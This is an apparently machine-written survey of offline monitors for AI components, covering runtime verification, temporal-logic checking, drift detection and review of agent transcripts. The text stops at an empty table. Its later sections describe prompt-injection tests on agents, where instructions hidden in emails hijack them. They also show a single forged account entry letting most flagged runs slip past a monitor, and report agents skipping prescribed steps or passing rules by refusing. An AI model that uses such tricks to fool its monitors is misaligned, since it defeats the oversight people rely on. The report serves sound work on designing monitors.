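# Offline AI monitors: supervising an AI component during development and after deployment

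## What an offline AI monitor is

An offline AI monitor is a separate unit that examines records of what an AI component has done and reports failures to the people responsible for it. The component's output has usually taken effect by the time the monitor has evaluated it, so people can't rely on the monitor to stop harmful actions. Developers use offline monitors while building a component, for example to check the logs of a training run. Operators use them after deployment, for example to compare a month of medical predictions with the patients' actual outcomes. A runtime monitor, or online monitor, instead evaluates behaviour while the component runs and can trigger a block, a warning or a fallback.

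Much of the vocabulary predates today's AI and comes from runtime verification, a branch of computer science that checks single runs of a program against a stated rule. In *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, Leucker and Schallhart (2008) define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". A trace is the sequence of a program's states or actions up to some point. They call a monitor online if it follows the current run step by step, and offline if it works on recorded runs.

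### Component, record and verdict

The AI component is the trained model, or the part of a larger system built on it, whose behaviour needs supervising. Examples include a weld classifier on a factory line and a language model that writes and runs code. The record is whatever the operator stores about the component, such as its inputs, outputs, internal signals and actions. For a language-model agent, which is a model that acts through tools such as a command line or a browser, the record is a transcript of instructions, tool calls and results. It often includes the chain of thought, the written reasoning the model produces before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists hardware, user interactions, inputs and outputs, internal computations and the chain of thought as points where an operator can monitor a system. An offline monitor can use data from any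 of these points if someone saved it.

*A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (Cassar, Francalanza and colleagues, 2017) uses as its running example the rule that a user cannot make a transaction before a login. If the record shows a transaction first, the verdict is "false", whatever happens later. If it shows a login first, the rule holds for good. If the user has so far done neither, the verdict is "inconclusive", because the next event could settle the matter either way. Leucker and Schallhart insist on this third value because a monitor with only two would have to call a run correct one step before it went wrong.

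Rules for AI components are rarely this precise. The monitor judges the component against a standard, and its verdict may be a probability or a suspicion score. Sometimes the standard is ground truth, the correct answer or actual outcome, which often becomes available only later. Otherwise people have to write down what they expect. *Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) gives the example of a model that recommends treatments after training on data from several hospitals. In one hospital, the model may have to follow local protocols that it does not contain. The monitor flags departures from such expectations but does not decide what they should be. The paper discusses run-time monitors, but the point applies equally to offline ones. If the standard is badly chosen, a monitor can report no problems while the component is failing.

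*AgentSpy* (2026), a framework for studying AI agents, is a simple example of the whole sequence. One program starts an isolated computing environment. A second sets up the agent inside it, runs the agent on a task and collects the files the run produces. After the first program copies those files out, a third analyses them and writes a report.

### Phase and the power to block

Writers on AI monitoring often conflate two questions. The first is whether the monitor serves the people building the component or the people operating it. The second is whether the monitor's verdict can stop an output before it takes effect.

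The word "monitoring" by itself answers neither. The Australian Government's guidance page *Monitor* uses it as the name of a life-cycle stage after deployment, and puts both performance evaluation and intervention under that heading. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) spreads monitoring over development as well as operational use. The US standards institute NIST (2026) describes the common terminology of post-deployment monitoring as still nascent. The two questions are independent, and all four combinations occur:

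| | The verdict can block the output | The verdict cannot block the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Development | A filter that stops an agent's network calls during a test | A program that reads training logs overnight |
| Deployment | A filter that holds back a payment | A reviewer that reads last week's transcripts |

This report covers the right-hand column. Much recent writing on deployed agents belongs in the left-hand one. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), for instance, discusses "field monitoring" after deployment and requires monitors of AI agents to examine actions before they have external effects. By contrast, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, examines how AI developers monitor agents working inside their own companies. Separate AI models review the agents' transcripts and flag suspicious activity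 for human reviewers. Some of these agents help train new models. Such an agent counts as deployed even though the model it helps train is still in development, because the phase refers to the component being supervised.

Whether a monitor is offline depends on how engineers connect it, including where its input comes from and what its verdict can trigger, and not on the software alone. *From Model Checking to Runtime Verification and Back* (2018) points out that a tool capable of online monitoring can also work offline, but not every offline tool can work online. Of the eight monitoring tools that Cassar and colleagues compared, four could run either way and one worked only offline.

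One installation can both monitor an agent at runtime and record its activity for offline review. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes an interceptor that sits between an agent and the model and tools it calls. For each event, the interceptor decides whether to forward it, remove data that the task does not need, or block it. The agent continues from an accepted trace, which leaves out blocked events. The interceptor also keeps an audit trace of everything it observed, with each verdict attached, which a compliance reviewer can examine afterwards.

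### An architecture with both kinds of monitor

Kaakai and Raffi (2023) describe an industrial version of this arrangement in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*. They start from the common engineering assumption that, although a model with 99% accuracy makes one wrong prediction in a hundred, no single wrong prediction causes a disaster in a well-designed system, because the designers have removed single points of failure. Persistent failure is more worrying because the longer the model keeps getting things wrong, the more likely it is that another part of the system will fail at the same time.

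In Kaakai and Raffi's design, the "product", which contains one or more AI models, receives data from sensors and produces an output. An online monitor receives the same inputs, the product's outputs and some of its internal states, which it reads through probes in the code or hardware. A controller then combines the product's output with the monitor's verdict, using rules specific to the application, and issues a "safe output", which is the only output that reaches the rest of the system.

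A data collector continuously gathers operational data for a complementary offline function. This function's tasks may include computing metrics that need accumulated data and looking for drift, a change over time in the data the component receives or in the relation between that data and the correct answer. They may also include maintaining the online monitor by tuning some of its parameters and supervising it as a "hypervisor". The offline function does not send the controller anything about the AI model's current output.

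"Multi-timescale" in the title refers to the online monitor, which is meant to work over the present moment, a window of the near past and a window of the near future. Near-past monitoring would catch an output that has begun to oscillate over several clock cycles. Although it looks backwards, it is still runtime monitoring, because its verdict reaches the controller in time to change what the system does next.

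Kaakai and Raffi also pass on five design principles from Confiance.ai, a French research programme with large industrial partners:

- The monitor should detect anomalies completely while keeping false alarms to a minimum.
- Its sophistication should be in proportion to how critical the AI function is.
- It should be "smart" enough to manage complexity and performance, which is the vaguest of the five.
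- It should not share a dangerous cause of failure with the component it watches.
- It should not itself do unacceptable damage to the system's safety or security.

The industrial partners wrote these for online monitors. An offline monitor satisfies the last one fairly easily because it interacts with the running system only by logging events, though storing sensitive records creates its own security risks. The other four apply to it with little change.

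### Precision and recall on a welding line

Kaakai and Raffi tried part of the design at a Renault plant that makes rear axles. A human operator there inspects photographs of every weld and marks it compliant, non-compliant or unknown. Robots do the welding and nearly all welds are good, which makes it hard for the operator to stay attentive. Renault therefore developed a classifier to give a preliminary judgement. The classifier performs well only within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a component is meant to work. Of these conditions, brightness and blur mattered most. The engineers found the acceptable range of each by testing the classifier on altered images, then wrote rules that raise an alarm when a photograph falls outside either range.

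LNE, a French testing and certification body, evaluated these rules on 11,000 images. In this test, a "failure" was an image with medium or heavy disturbance. Two of the measures, recall and precision, are used throughout the study of monitors. Recall is the share of real failures that the monitor flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are real failures. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

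| Disturbance | Recall | Precision | False alarms for every 1,000 disturbed images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.90 | 0.68 | about 420 |
| Horizontal motion blur | 0.96 | 0.68 | about 450 |
| Too dark | 0.99 | 0.79 | about 260 |
| Too bright | 1.00 | 0.75 | about 330 |

For vertical blur, the monitor detects 900 of every 1,000 blurred images. It also raises about 420 alarms on images that are fine. Kaakai and Raffi consider the recall good or very good, but the number of false alarms still too high.

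Precision also depends on how common failures are, unlike the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags. For illustration, if half the images in a test were too dark, the recall and precision in the table would mean that the monitor flags about 26% of the normal ones. In a plant where only 10 images in 1,000 were too dark, the same monitor would still catch practically all 10, but it would also flag about 260 of the 990 normal images, and its precision would fall to roughly 4%. Real failures of a deployed component tend to be rare, so precision measured on a test set with many failures can greatly overstate the monitor's precision after deployment.

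The LNE figures date from 2023 and describe the live, present-moment monitor. Kaakai and Raffi had no results yet for the near-past and near-future functions and give no measurements of the offline function. They focus on recall because missing a bad weld is dangerous, but the evaluation counted bad photographs rather than bad welds. If the classifier misjudged a weld in a sharp, well-lit photograph, this monitor would not raise an alarm.

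LNE could compute recall because the disturbed images were known. With a deployed component, usually nobody has a full list of the real failures. One substitute is to give the monitor planted test transcripts, which are constructed records containing a known failure, and see whether it flags them. Recall measured this way still leaves out activity that never reaches the monitor. How much it leaves out depends on the monitor's coverage, which is the share of the component's activity, and of the kinds of failure that matter, that the monitor can examine.

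### Places in the life cycle

The European Union's AI Act places continuing duties on suppliers of high-risk AI systems. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) describes how one might show, throughout such a system's life, that it deserves trust. The paper places monitoring in a post-deployment phase, along with operational use and evaluation and analysis, which follows a pre-deployment phase of design, development and deployment. It does not use the term "AI-monitor" or describe separate monitoring units, so it cannot be cited for where such units should go.

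Before deployment, decisions rest on what Stettinger and colleagues call leading metrics, which depend on assumptions because the system has not yet been used in the real world. After deployment, lagging metrics can be computed from actual operation, a task well suited to an offline monitor. In-service monitoring can then measure whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which could only be estimated earlier. If the developers change the system, the data they have gathered may no longer apply, and they fall back on leading metrics.

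Another of their quantities, the "current residual risk", requires a runtime monitor. They define it as the difference between the conditions a system faces at a given instant and the operational design domain for which it is certified. When a self-driving car leaves that domain, it has to react, if necessary by stopping safely. An offline monitor could compute the same difference from the logs the next day and count how often the car left the domain, but that would be too late to help the car react.

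Stettinger and colleagues describe an assurance process that they apply both during development and after deployment. Developers run the system under test, log what it does, and evaluate the metrics in a separate step. This is offline monitoring because the evaluation happens after the recording, although Stettinger and colleagues do not use the term "monitoring" for the phase before deployment.

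*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes at least three layers of human oversight, based on who can act on a problem. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs before harm occurs, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-written report on a patient. In systemic oversight, someone watches behaviour across many cases to retrain or redesign the system, as when a designer tracks drift. In compliance oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to demand retraining.

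Offline monitors fit the systemic layer best. They fit the compliance layer less clearly, because Gaube and colleagues describe it as monitoring "in real-time", though their own example uses reports that arrive after treatment. Their notion of intervention is broad enough to include retraining and redesign. An offline verdict can therefore lead to an intervention that changes the system and its future outputs, even though the output that prompted it can no longer be changed.

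### Tests, audits and human reviewers

A one-off test checks how a component handles inputs that the tester chose, while a monitor keeps checking how it handles whatever inputs arrive. Leucker and Schallhart call runtime verification a form of passive testing, and say that building a monitor into the final system amounts to "testing forever". According to *Evaluation and Monitoring*, a chapter on medical AI, both are needed because evaluation confirms that a tool performs well enough locally before it influences any decision, and monitoring confirms that it continues to. The COVID-19 pandemic changed patient populations, treatments and record-keeping so quickly that many clinical models no longer fit current conditions, yet their predictions appeared as confident as before. Tests run in 2019 could not have detected this. During development, an offline monitor may also read the records that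 tests produce.

An audit is periodic and usually covers more than an offline monitor does. Stettinger and colleagues note that an organisation may have to undergo audits and retests, among other things, to renew a certificate. An auditor may examine documents, responsibilities and procedures as well as the component's behaviour. The auditor can use the offline monitor's reports as evidence, but should also check whether the monitor works.

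Human reviewers are harder to separate from offline monitors, because a person can do a monitor's job. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, a senior radiologist audits past decisions, which is offline monitoring done by hand. In the pipelines that GovAI describes, an AI monitor reads the transcripts and human reviewers then judge what it has flagged, so they never see a failure that the monitor missed.

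*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers rarely watched their coding agents in real time and mostly reviewed only the final output. If a developer reads the code before accepting it, the review works as a gate for the code, because the developer can still reject it. But the review comes too late to stop any commands the agent ran while working, and the developer may never learn of them without looking at the transcript.

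### Two hard cases

In shadow mode, which medical researchers call silent mode, a component runs on live data but its outputs affect nothing. A hospital might run a diagnostic model on every new scan and store the answers where no doctor sees them. *The SMART+ Framework* mentions shadow mode as one way of testing continuously. Definitions of an offline monitor based on timing don't work well here, because the output never takes effect, so even a verdict a year later counts as being in time. A better criterion is whether the verdict can affect the output. In shadow mode there is nothing to block, so a monitor that judges the stored answers is offline. It belongs to the development phase if the hospital has not yet decided whether to adopt the model, even though the data are as real as they would be in service. Engineers can also put a runtime monitor in shadow mode by logging its alarms without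 connecting them to the controller, and it works as an offline monitor for as long as the alarms stay unconnected.

Cassar and colleagues warn that people often confuse offline monitoring with asynchronous online monitoring. An asynchronous monitor runs alongside the system and processes events at its own pace while the system continues. An offline monitor, in their usage, receives a recorded trace, generally a complete one. A reviewer, human or machine, that reads the record of each action one minute after the agent takes it can look offline, but by this standard it is an online monitor with a delay.

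For safety, what the reviewer can still do matters more than when it reads the agent's actions. If it can only send a report, it is an offline monitor with a short delay. If it can suspend the agent, it is an offline monitor for the action it has just read and a runtime monitor for the next one. If the action was a payment that the bank holds for an hour, a verdict after one minute can still cancel it, so the reviewer is also a runtime monitor for that payment.

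Designers can also decide for each action whether the system waits for the monitor. Cassar and colleagues describe systems that let most events through and pause only at checkpoints, or only at events that could break the rule. In the login example, the system would wait for the monitor's verdict on each transaction but not on logins. Similarly, an agent might edit files without waiting, while a reviewer reads the edits a minute later, but need a verdict before it sends an email.

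## What a complete record lets a monitor judge

A runtime monitor and an offline monitor can apply the same rule to the same run, return different verdicts, and both be correct. The runtime monitor has only the part of the run that has happened so far, called a prefix, and its verdict must hold whatever happens next. The offline monitor has the whole run. This makes little difference for some rules, but for others only the offline monitor can ever reach a verdict.

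### Live verdicts on a prefix

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) exactly defines the three verdicts from the login example. The verdict is "true" if the rule holds in every possible continuation of the run, "false" if it holds in none, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The paper expresses rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". A prefix of the run is "good" if it already guarantees compliance and "bad" if it already rules it out. Under this definition a monitor has to report a violation at the earliest possible step, because a prefix becomes bad as soon as no continuation could satisfy the rule.

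For example, a rule might require an agent to acknowledge every warning within five steps. The table shows two invented runs with one event per step. They differ only at steps 9 and 12.

| Step | Run A | Live verdict on A | Run B | Live verdict on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads a file | inconclusive | reads a file | inconclusive |
| 2 | warning | inconclusive | warning | inconclusive |
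| 3 | edits | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
| 4 | acknowledges | inconclusive | acknowledges | inconclusive |
| 5 | edits | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
| 6 | warning | inconclusive | warning | inconclusive |
| 7 | edits | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
| 8 | edits | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
| 9 | acknowledges | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
| 10 | edits | inconclusive | edits | inconclusive |
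| 11 | edits | inconclusive | edits | false |
| 12 | edits | inconclusive | acknowledges | false |
| Verdict on the finished run | | true | | false |

In run B, the deadline for the second warning passes at step 11. The live verdict turns false at once, and the late acknowledgement can't change it. An offline monitor would reach the same verdict, but later. In run A, the agent does everything right, yet the live verdict is still inconclusive at step 12, because a thirteenth step could bring a warning that the agent ignores. To confirm that the agent complied, a monitor needs information that the run is over. For this rule, hindsight helps an operator measure what share of runs were compliant, but it doesn't help catch violations.

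A live monitor can judge individual warnings if it waits long enough. *RTAMT* (2025) presents a tool for monitoring robots and other physical systems. For any rule that refers to events at most *h* steps ahead, the tool waits until step *t* + *h* to judge step *t*. With the five-step rule, it would judge the warning at step 6 when step 11 is over.

### Reading the record backwards

To judge a warning, a monitor needs information from later in the run. A program that reads the record from the end already has that information when it reaches the warning. Roşu and Havelund's *Synthesizing Dynamic Programming Algorithms from Linear Temporal Logic Formulae* (2001) turned this idea into a general method. The method splits a rule into parts and works backwards from the last event, checking at each event whether each part holds from there onwards. The answers for one event depend only on that event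 and on the answers for the event after it, so the program needs to store only two rows of bits at a time, one row of answers for each of the two events.

For the looser rule that the agent must eventually acknowledge every warning, two bits per step are enough:

Aᵢ = (event *i* is an acknowledgement) or Aᵢ₊₁

Rᵢ = (event *i* is not a warning, or Aᵢ) and Rᵢ₊₁

Here A is true if an acknowledgement comes at step *i* or later, and R is true if the agent obeys the rule from step *i* to the end. After the last event, A is false and R is true. The verdict on the whole run is R₁.

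To check the five-step rule, the program can replace A with a count of the steps to the next acknowledgement. In run B the count is 0 at step 12 and rises by one with each step backwards, so it reaches 6 at step 6. There is a warning at step 6, and 6 is more than 5, so R becomes false and stays false back to step 1. In run A the count is 3 at the second warning and 2 at the first, so R stays true. Run B still satisfies the looser rule, because the warning is eventually acknowledged, at step 12.

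Roşu and Havelund's method reads the record of a run backwards, and its running time is proportional to the length of the run multiplied by the length of the rule. They call the need to read backwards a "serious drawback" for anyone who wants warnings while the program is still running. They also had a method that reads forwards, but it was less efficient. An offline monitor can read backwards because the whole record is already in storage.

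An exact live verdict is harder to compute because the monitor must account for every possible future. Bauer and colleagues translate each rule into a small state machine that reads events as they arrive. Running the machine takes little compute, but in the worst case its size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. *A Counting Semantics for Monitoring LTL Specifications over Finite Traces* (2018) notes that exact three-valued evaluation of a prefix requires a PSPACE-complete algorithm, which means no known method is fast in all cases. The paper's faster substitute can't always detect when a rule is bound to hold or fail.

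Other offline methods differ more from live monitoring. *Efficient Offline Monitoring of Linear Temporal Logic with Bit Vectors* (2020) describes a monitor that first converts the log into a string of bits for each basic condition, marking the steps where that condition holds. The monitor can then jump to any part of the record, and it needs only a single lookup to evaluate "always" or "eventually" for the entire run.

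Reading a trace backwards has no advantage when a rule concerns the past. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) notes that operators about the past mean the same as operators about the future on a reversed trace. A monitor can therefore check "every deletion follows an approval" forwards as easily as it can check "an acknowledgement follows every warning" backwards. A runtime monitor can check the deletion rule as soon as a deletion happens, so a team that can phrase its rules in terms of the past will detect little more by waiting for the complete record.

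### Rules that no prefix can settle

The five-step rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, because every run that violates it has a finite prefix that proves the violation. With a co-safety property, such as "the agent eventually files a report", every run that satisfies the property has a finite prefix that proves it does. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) gives "*s* occurs infinitely often" as a property that is neither. After any finite prefix, *s* may still occur infinitely often or never again, so no prefix can prove that a run satisfies or violates the property.

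*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) gives a more practical example, the rule that every request is eventually acknowledged, with no deadline. A live monitor's verdict on this rule is inconclusive at every step of every run, because any open request may still be acknowledged and a future request may never be. An offline monitor can detect a breach of this looser rule from the finished record, as it would if the agent in run B had never acknowledged the second warning.

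Bauer and colleagues split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false" to give a more useful live answer for such rules. The monitor reports "presumably false" while a request is open and "presumably true" after the acknowledgement. An operator can act on this, but the monitor can't distinguish a slow agent from one that has forgotten the request until the run ends.

All this assumes that the run has ended, but many offline monitors read records of systems that are still running. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues that a live monitor observes a finite piece of an endless behaviour, and that it is a mistake to treat that piece as a short completed run. The argument also applies to last month's log of a service that never stops. If a warning came in just before midnight on the last day, its acknowledgement may be in the next file. The transcript of an agent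 that has finished its task can be treated as a completed run, provided the record shows that the agent finished. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) uses an explicit marker for the final state of a trace. At each step, its monitor evaluates what remains of the rule twice, once as if the run ended there and once as if it continued.

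Even when a run has finished, someone has to decide how to treat obligations that are still open at the end. Suppose a rule requires some event after a warning, and the run stops two steps after the agent receives one. Bauer and colleagues describe strong and weak conventions from earlier work. Under a strong convention, the run violates the rule if the required event never came. Under a weak one, the monitor assumes that the run would have satisfied the rule had it continued. The strong convention seems right for an agent that declared its work complete, and the weak one for a run that a power cut interrupted. Rules that require an event "infinitely often" are the hardest to handle, because no finite run contains infinitely many events. On the usual finite-run reading, such a rule holds exactly when the event occurs at the last step, which is unlikely to be what its writer meant.

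### Checking logs against a procedure

Companies have long applied rules of this kind to business records. In conformance checking, an analyst compares the event log of a process with a model of how the process should run. The model might require two checks for any purchase order above a million euros, or forbid one person from both requesting and approving a payment. Differences between the log and the model can point to fraud or to an outdated model. Analysts traditionally wait until the log is complete. Newer "streaming" methods compare each event with the model as it arrives and report deviations immediately.

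Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, apply the approach to language-model agents. They give each rule a weight and score a finished run by the satisfied rules' share of the total weight. The same rules can also block tool calls during a run, but only where an unfinished run can prove a violation. For example, a rule that one tool call must follow another within a set number of steps can be enforced once those steps have passed. Elkoussy and Perez use the offline check for rules that require something to happen eventually.

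They tested seven models on arithmetic tasks that prescribed which tools to call and in what order, with 360 runs per model in each setting. Without live enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct final answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of its calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had a higher compliance score, 0.87 against DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 0.74, but answered correctly in only 43% of runs. A monitor that checked only final answers would have missed DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shortcuts. The tasks were artificial, and the order of the steps doesn't matter in many real jobs, but it does when the procedure exists for safety. For example, a medical agent must check for contraindications before it recommends a drug.

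Another of Elkoussy and Perez's rules requires that every file path, identifier and number in the final answer has appeared in the output of some tool. They used it on questions about where certain functions and classes are in 16 public Python repositories. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of the correct answers satisfied the rule. Its accuracy, like that of the other models, tended to be lower for less popular repositories, so it had most likely memorised popular code during training. An answer from memory becomes wrong if somebody moves the function. Checking the whole record reveals this problem, which checking only the answers would miss.

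### Detecting a slow change

Some failures aren't visible in any single run. If a classifier's error rate rises from 2% to 4%, each new error looks just like the old ones, and only the accumulated results show that something has changed. The standard tool for detecting such a shift is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, when statisticians were developing methods for industrial quality control. It keeps a running score that starts at zero:

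Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the latest observation, p₀ is its probability under the old error rate, and p₁ is its probability under the new one. The log-likelihood ratio, log(p₁/p₀), is positive when the observation fits the new rate better. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

For a rise in the error rate from 2% to 4%, each error adds ln(0.04/0.02), or about 0.693, to the score. Each correct prediction changes it by ln(0.96/0.98), or about −0.021, so one error outweighs about 33 correct predictions. While the error rate stays at 2%, the score tends to fall and keeps returning to zero. Without the floor at zero, a long period of good performance would build up a large negative score that would hide a later deterioration.

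Once the error rate is 4%, the score rises on average by

0.04 × ln(0.04/0.02) + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) ≈ 0.0079

per prediction. This number is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new distribution from the old one, a measure of how much evidence an average observation provides that the change has happened. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) gives the resulting rule for the expected delay:

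delay ≈ ln(mean time between false alarms) / divergence

If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 labelled predictions, the threshold is ln(100,000), or about 11.5. The delay is then 11.5 / 0.0079, or about 1,450 labelled predictions. The component makes about 58 errors during that delay, compared with 29 at the old rate.

The size of the change in error rate affects the delay much more than the tolerance for false alarms does. Allowing only one false alarm per million predictions adds about 290 predictions to the delay. If the error rate rises only to 3%, and the operator designs the score for that change, the delay grows to about 5,200 predictions. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the delay is about 140 predictions.

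These figures are conservative approximations. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) shows that with a threshold of 11.5, the mean time to a false alarm is at least 100,000 observations. An operator could therefore lower the threshold somewhat, after testing it by simulation, and detect the change sooner. The paper's upper bound on the average delay is about 1,760 predictions for this example.

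Detecting a change takes time because each observation provides little evidence, so a faster computer or a live connection would not remove the delay. *Window-Limited CUSUM* reports that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case average delay of any procedure with the same limit on false alarms, provided the distributions before and after the change are known. A runtime monitor also has to wait for the same labels as an offline one, and for many deployed models these arrive weeks or months after the prediction.

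The weak point in practice is the assumption that both error rates are known. A score designed to detect a rise from 2% to 4% tends to increase only when the true error rate is above about 2.9%. If the true rate rose to just 2.5%, the score would still tend to fall, and an alarm would come only by chance. The operator has to decide in advance how large a deterioration is worth detecting.

### Dating the change afterwards

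An alarm indicates that the error rate has probably changed, but not when. The date of the change determines which past outputs people should recheck, and it may point to the cause, such as a software update or a new camera. *Selective review of offline change point detection methods* (2018) distinguishes online methods, which try to detect a change as soon as it occurs, from offline methods, which divide up the data once all of it has arrived. Offline methods use observations from before and after the change.

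Suppose a component's error rate doubled after 6,000 labelled predictions, so that it made 120 errors in those 6,000 and 160 in the next 4,000. A CUSUM alarm would come at around prediction 7,450. An offline search, run on all 10,000 predictions, tries every possible dividing point, fits one error rate before it and another after it, and keeps the point that makes the data most probable. The data are about 30 million times more probable with a division at 6,000 than with a constant error rate of 2.8%.

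Adding a dividing point never worsens the fit, even if nothing has changed, so the search needs a constraint on the number of changes. The review describes this constraint as one of three parts of an offline method, along with a cost function and a search method. It keeps the search from treating every run of bad luck as a new change. *Data segmentation algorithms* (2020) notes that analysts often have to estimate both the number of changes and their locations. A year of records may well contain several updates and seasonal effects.

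Even in hindsight, a monitor can't date a small change precisely. In this example, placing the change 100 predictions too late makes the data about half as probable as the correct date does, which is only weak evidence against the wrong date. The search can narrow the date to a few hundred predictions. Data from months later barely help, because they contain no information about what happened around the time of the change.

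An operator may also want to date the change immediately after a live alarm, before much data from the new period exists. This is statistically awkward because the data stop where they looked most alarming. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) says that researchers had largely overlooked how to construct a reliable range of dates after an alarm. Earlier methods worked only for CUSUM, assumed that the analyst knew the distributions before and after the change, and had guarantees only in the limit of very long runs. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) offers a method that doesn't require the analyst to know either distribution.

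### What the log leaves out

A complete record contains only what somebody chose to log, which may not be enough to reveal an error. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, illustrates this with systems that normally emit the same signal at every step and can suffer an error that the observer doesn't see directly. In one system, a different signal always appears two steps after the error, so a live monitor can infer the error almost at once. In another, the different signal always appears eventually, but the wait can be arbitrarily long, so a monitor with a longer record has a better chance of catching it. In a third, the signal never changes, so a monitor can't distinguish runs with the error from runs without it, however long the record is.

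Agent records have gaps of this kind. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied an existing monitor for temporal rules to recorded agent runs from three public test collections. The largest, AgentDojo, tests whether instructions hidden in emails and other material can hijack an agent. The paper's general rules required approval before risky actions such as deletions, payments and sending data out. On runs of GPT-4o, these rules flagged 70% of the successful attacks but also 29% of the harmless runs.

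The false alarms occurred because none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contained an explicit approval, so the monitor flagged every risky action regardless of what came before it and did no better than a list of forbidden words would have. Better logging could not have fixed this, because each run has only one user message, at the start, and the user never gets a chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, a collection in which agents must ask for confirmation before they change anything, Kekatos and colleagues found permission from the user before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 runs. None of the three collections they monitored had real timestamps, so they had to write their own logs to demonstrate a rule that consent must be less than 24 hours old.

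The verdicts improved when the record did contain useful history. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, the rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs, though there were only 25 such runs. It also lowered detection from 79% to 70%. But an attacker can write into this history. When the researchers planted one line formatted like an account entry, 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged passed the check. They closed this gap by accepting a payee only if it came from the response to a lookup that the agent had actually made.

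### Rules that nobody wrote

Even with a complete record, a monitor needs a good rule to judge it by. Under Elkoussy and Perez's scoring, an agent that perfectly follows a harmful procedure gets full marks. A sensible rule can also miss its purpose. An agent that refuses to answer automatically passes their rule on file paths and identifiers, because it names no files. When they told the models to answer only from retrieved evidence, more runs satisfied the rule, but for the larger models most of the additional passes were refusals.

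Small mistakes in translating a rule into code can have the same effect. Kekatos and colleagues' program initially recognised approvals by looking for certain strings in tool names, including "ack", for "acknowledge". That string also occurs in "Slack", the name of a messaging service that some of the agents used. In a similar error, the program misclassified tools that only read data. The researchers found both errors when they validated the program, and fixing them raised the detection rate on AgentDojo from 62% to 70%.

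They could make that correction without rerunning any agents. People can apply a new or corrected rule to stored records after the run, as long as the log contains the fields the rule needs.

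## Why a late verdict is not a safeguard, and when it still prevents harm

People can apply new rules to an old record as often as they like, but no verdict changes what the component did. This suggests a short argument that an offline monitor is not a safeguard:

1. A safeguard against an action must change the outcome before the harm is complete.
2. An offline monitor reaches its verdict after the action.
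3. The monitor has no link to anything that could stop the action, such as a brake or a network filter.
4. Therefore, an offline monitor is not a safeguard against that action.

The argument is right that a late verdict can't prevent the action itself. Premise 3 is almost enough to show this, because even an instant verdict can't stop an action if nothing responds to it. But operators mostly care about the harm, which may come days after the action, and a person who reads the monitor's report can intervene in ways the monitor can't. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026), a study of the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, distinguishes alarms, which alert people that something needs attention, from interlocks, which restrict what the machine can do next. An offline monitor is a slow alarm, so its value depends on how quickly the harm develops.

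### The timing condition

Sakharov measures the available time from the start of a failure to the moment when a protection system can no longer prevent the consequence. Within that time, the system has to detect the problem, evaluate it, send a signal and operate the equipment, and the machine has to reach a safe state. A barrier that acts later doesn't give the intended protection, however reliable it is. For an offline monitor, the condition becomes:

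logging delay + queue + review + response < time until nobody can undo the harm

Both sides of the condition measure time from the action. The logging delay lasts until the record and any ground truth the verdict needs are available. The queue is the wait before the monitor processes the record. Review includes any human check of what the monitor flags. The response ends when the countermeasure takes effect, which may be long after someone opens the report. An operator who relies on this condition should use the longest plausible delays. If a monitor runs once a night, a record waits 12 hours on average but may wait 24.

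One event can have several consequences, each with its own deadline for prevention. At the collider, a stray beam may make a magnet lose its superconductivity before the beam damages any material, so a barrier can act too late to prevent the loss of superconductivity but in time to prevent the damage. *Risk and Machine Protection for Stored Magnetic and Beam Energies* (2016) advises engineers to record, for each chain of events, the time from the failure to the first abnormal release of energy and the time from that release to the damage. Slower chains may be easier to notice and interrupt.

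A timely verdict prevents harm only if the response to it is also right. *KnowSafe* (2023) compares methods of preventing hazards in simulations of an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. One method predicted hazards about as early as the best one did, yet it failed to prevent 49.1% of them.

### Four cases

The times in this table are illustrative. The monitor misses one deadline for the deletion and one for the hospital score, but its verdict can still prevent harm if the deletion is reversible or if the aim is to protect later patients.

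| Case | Logging | Queue | Review | Response | Total | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
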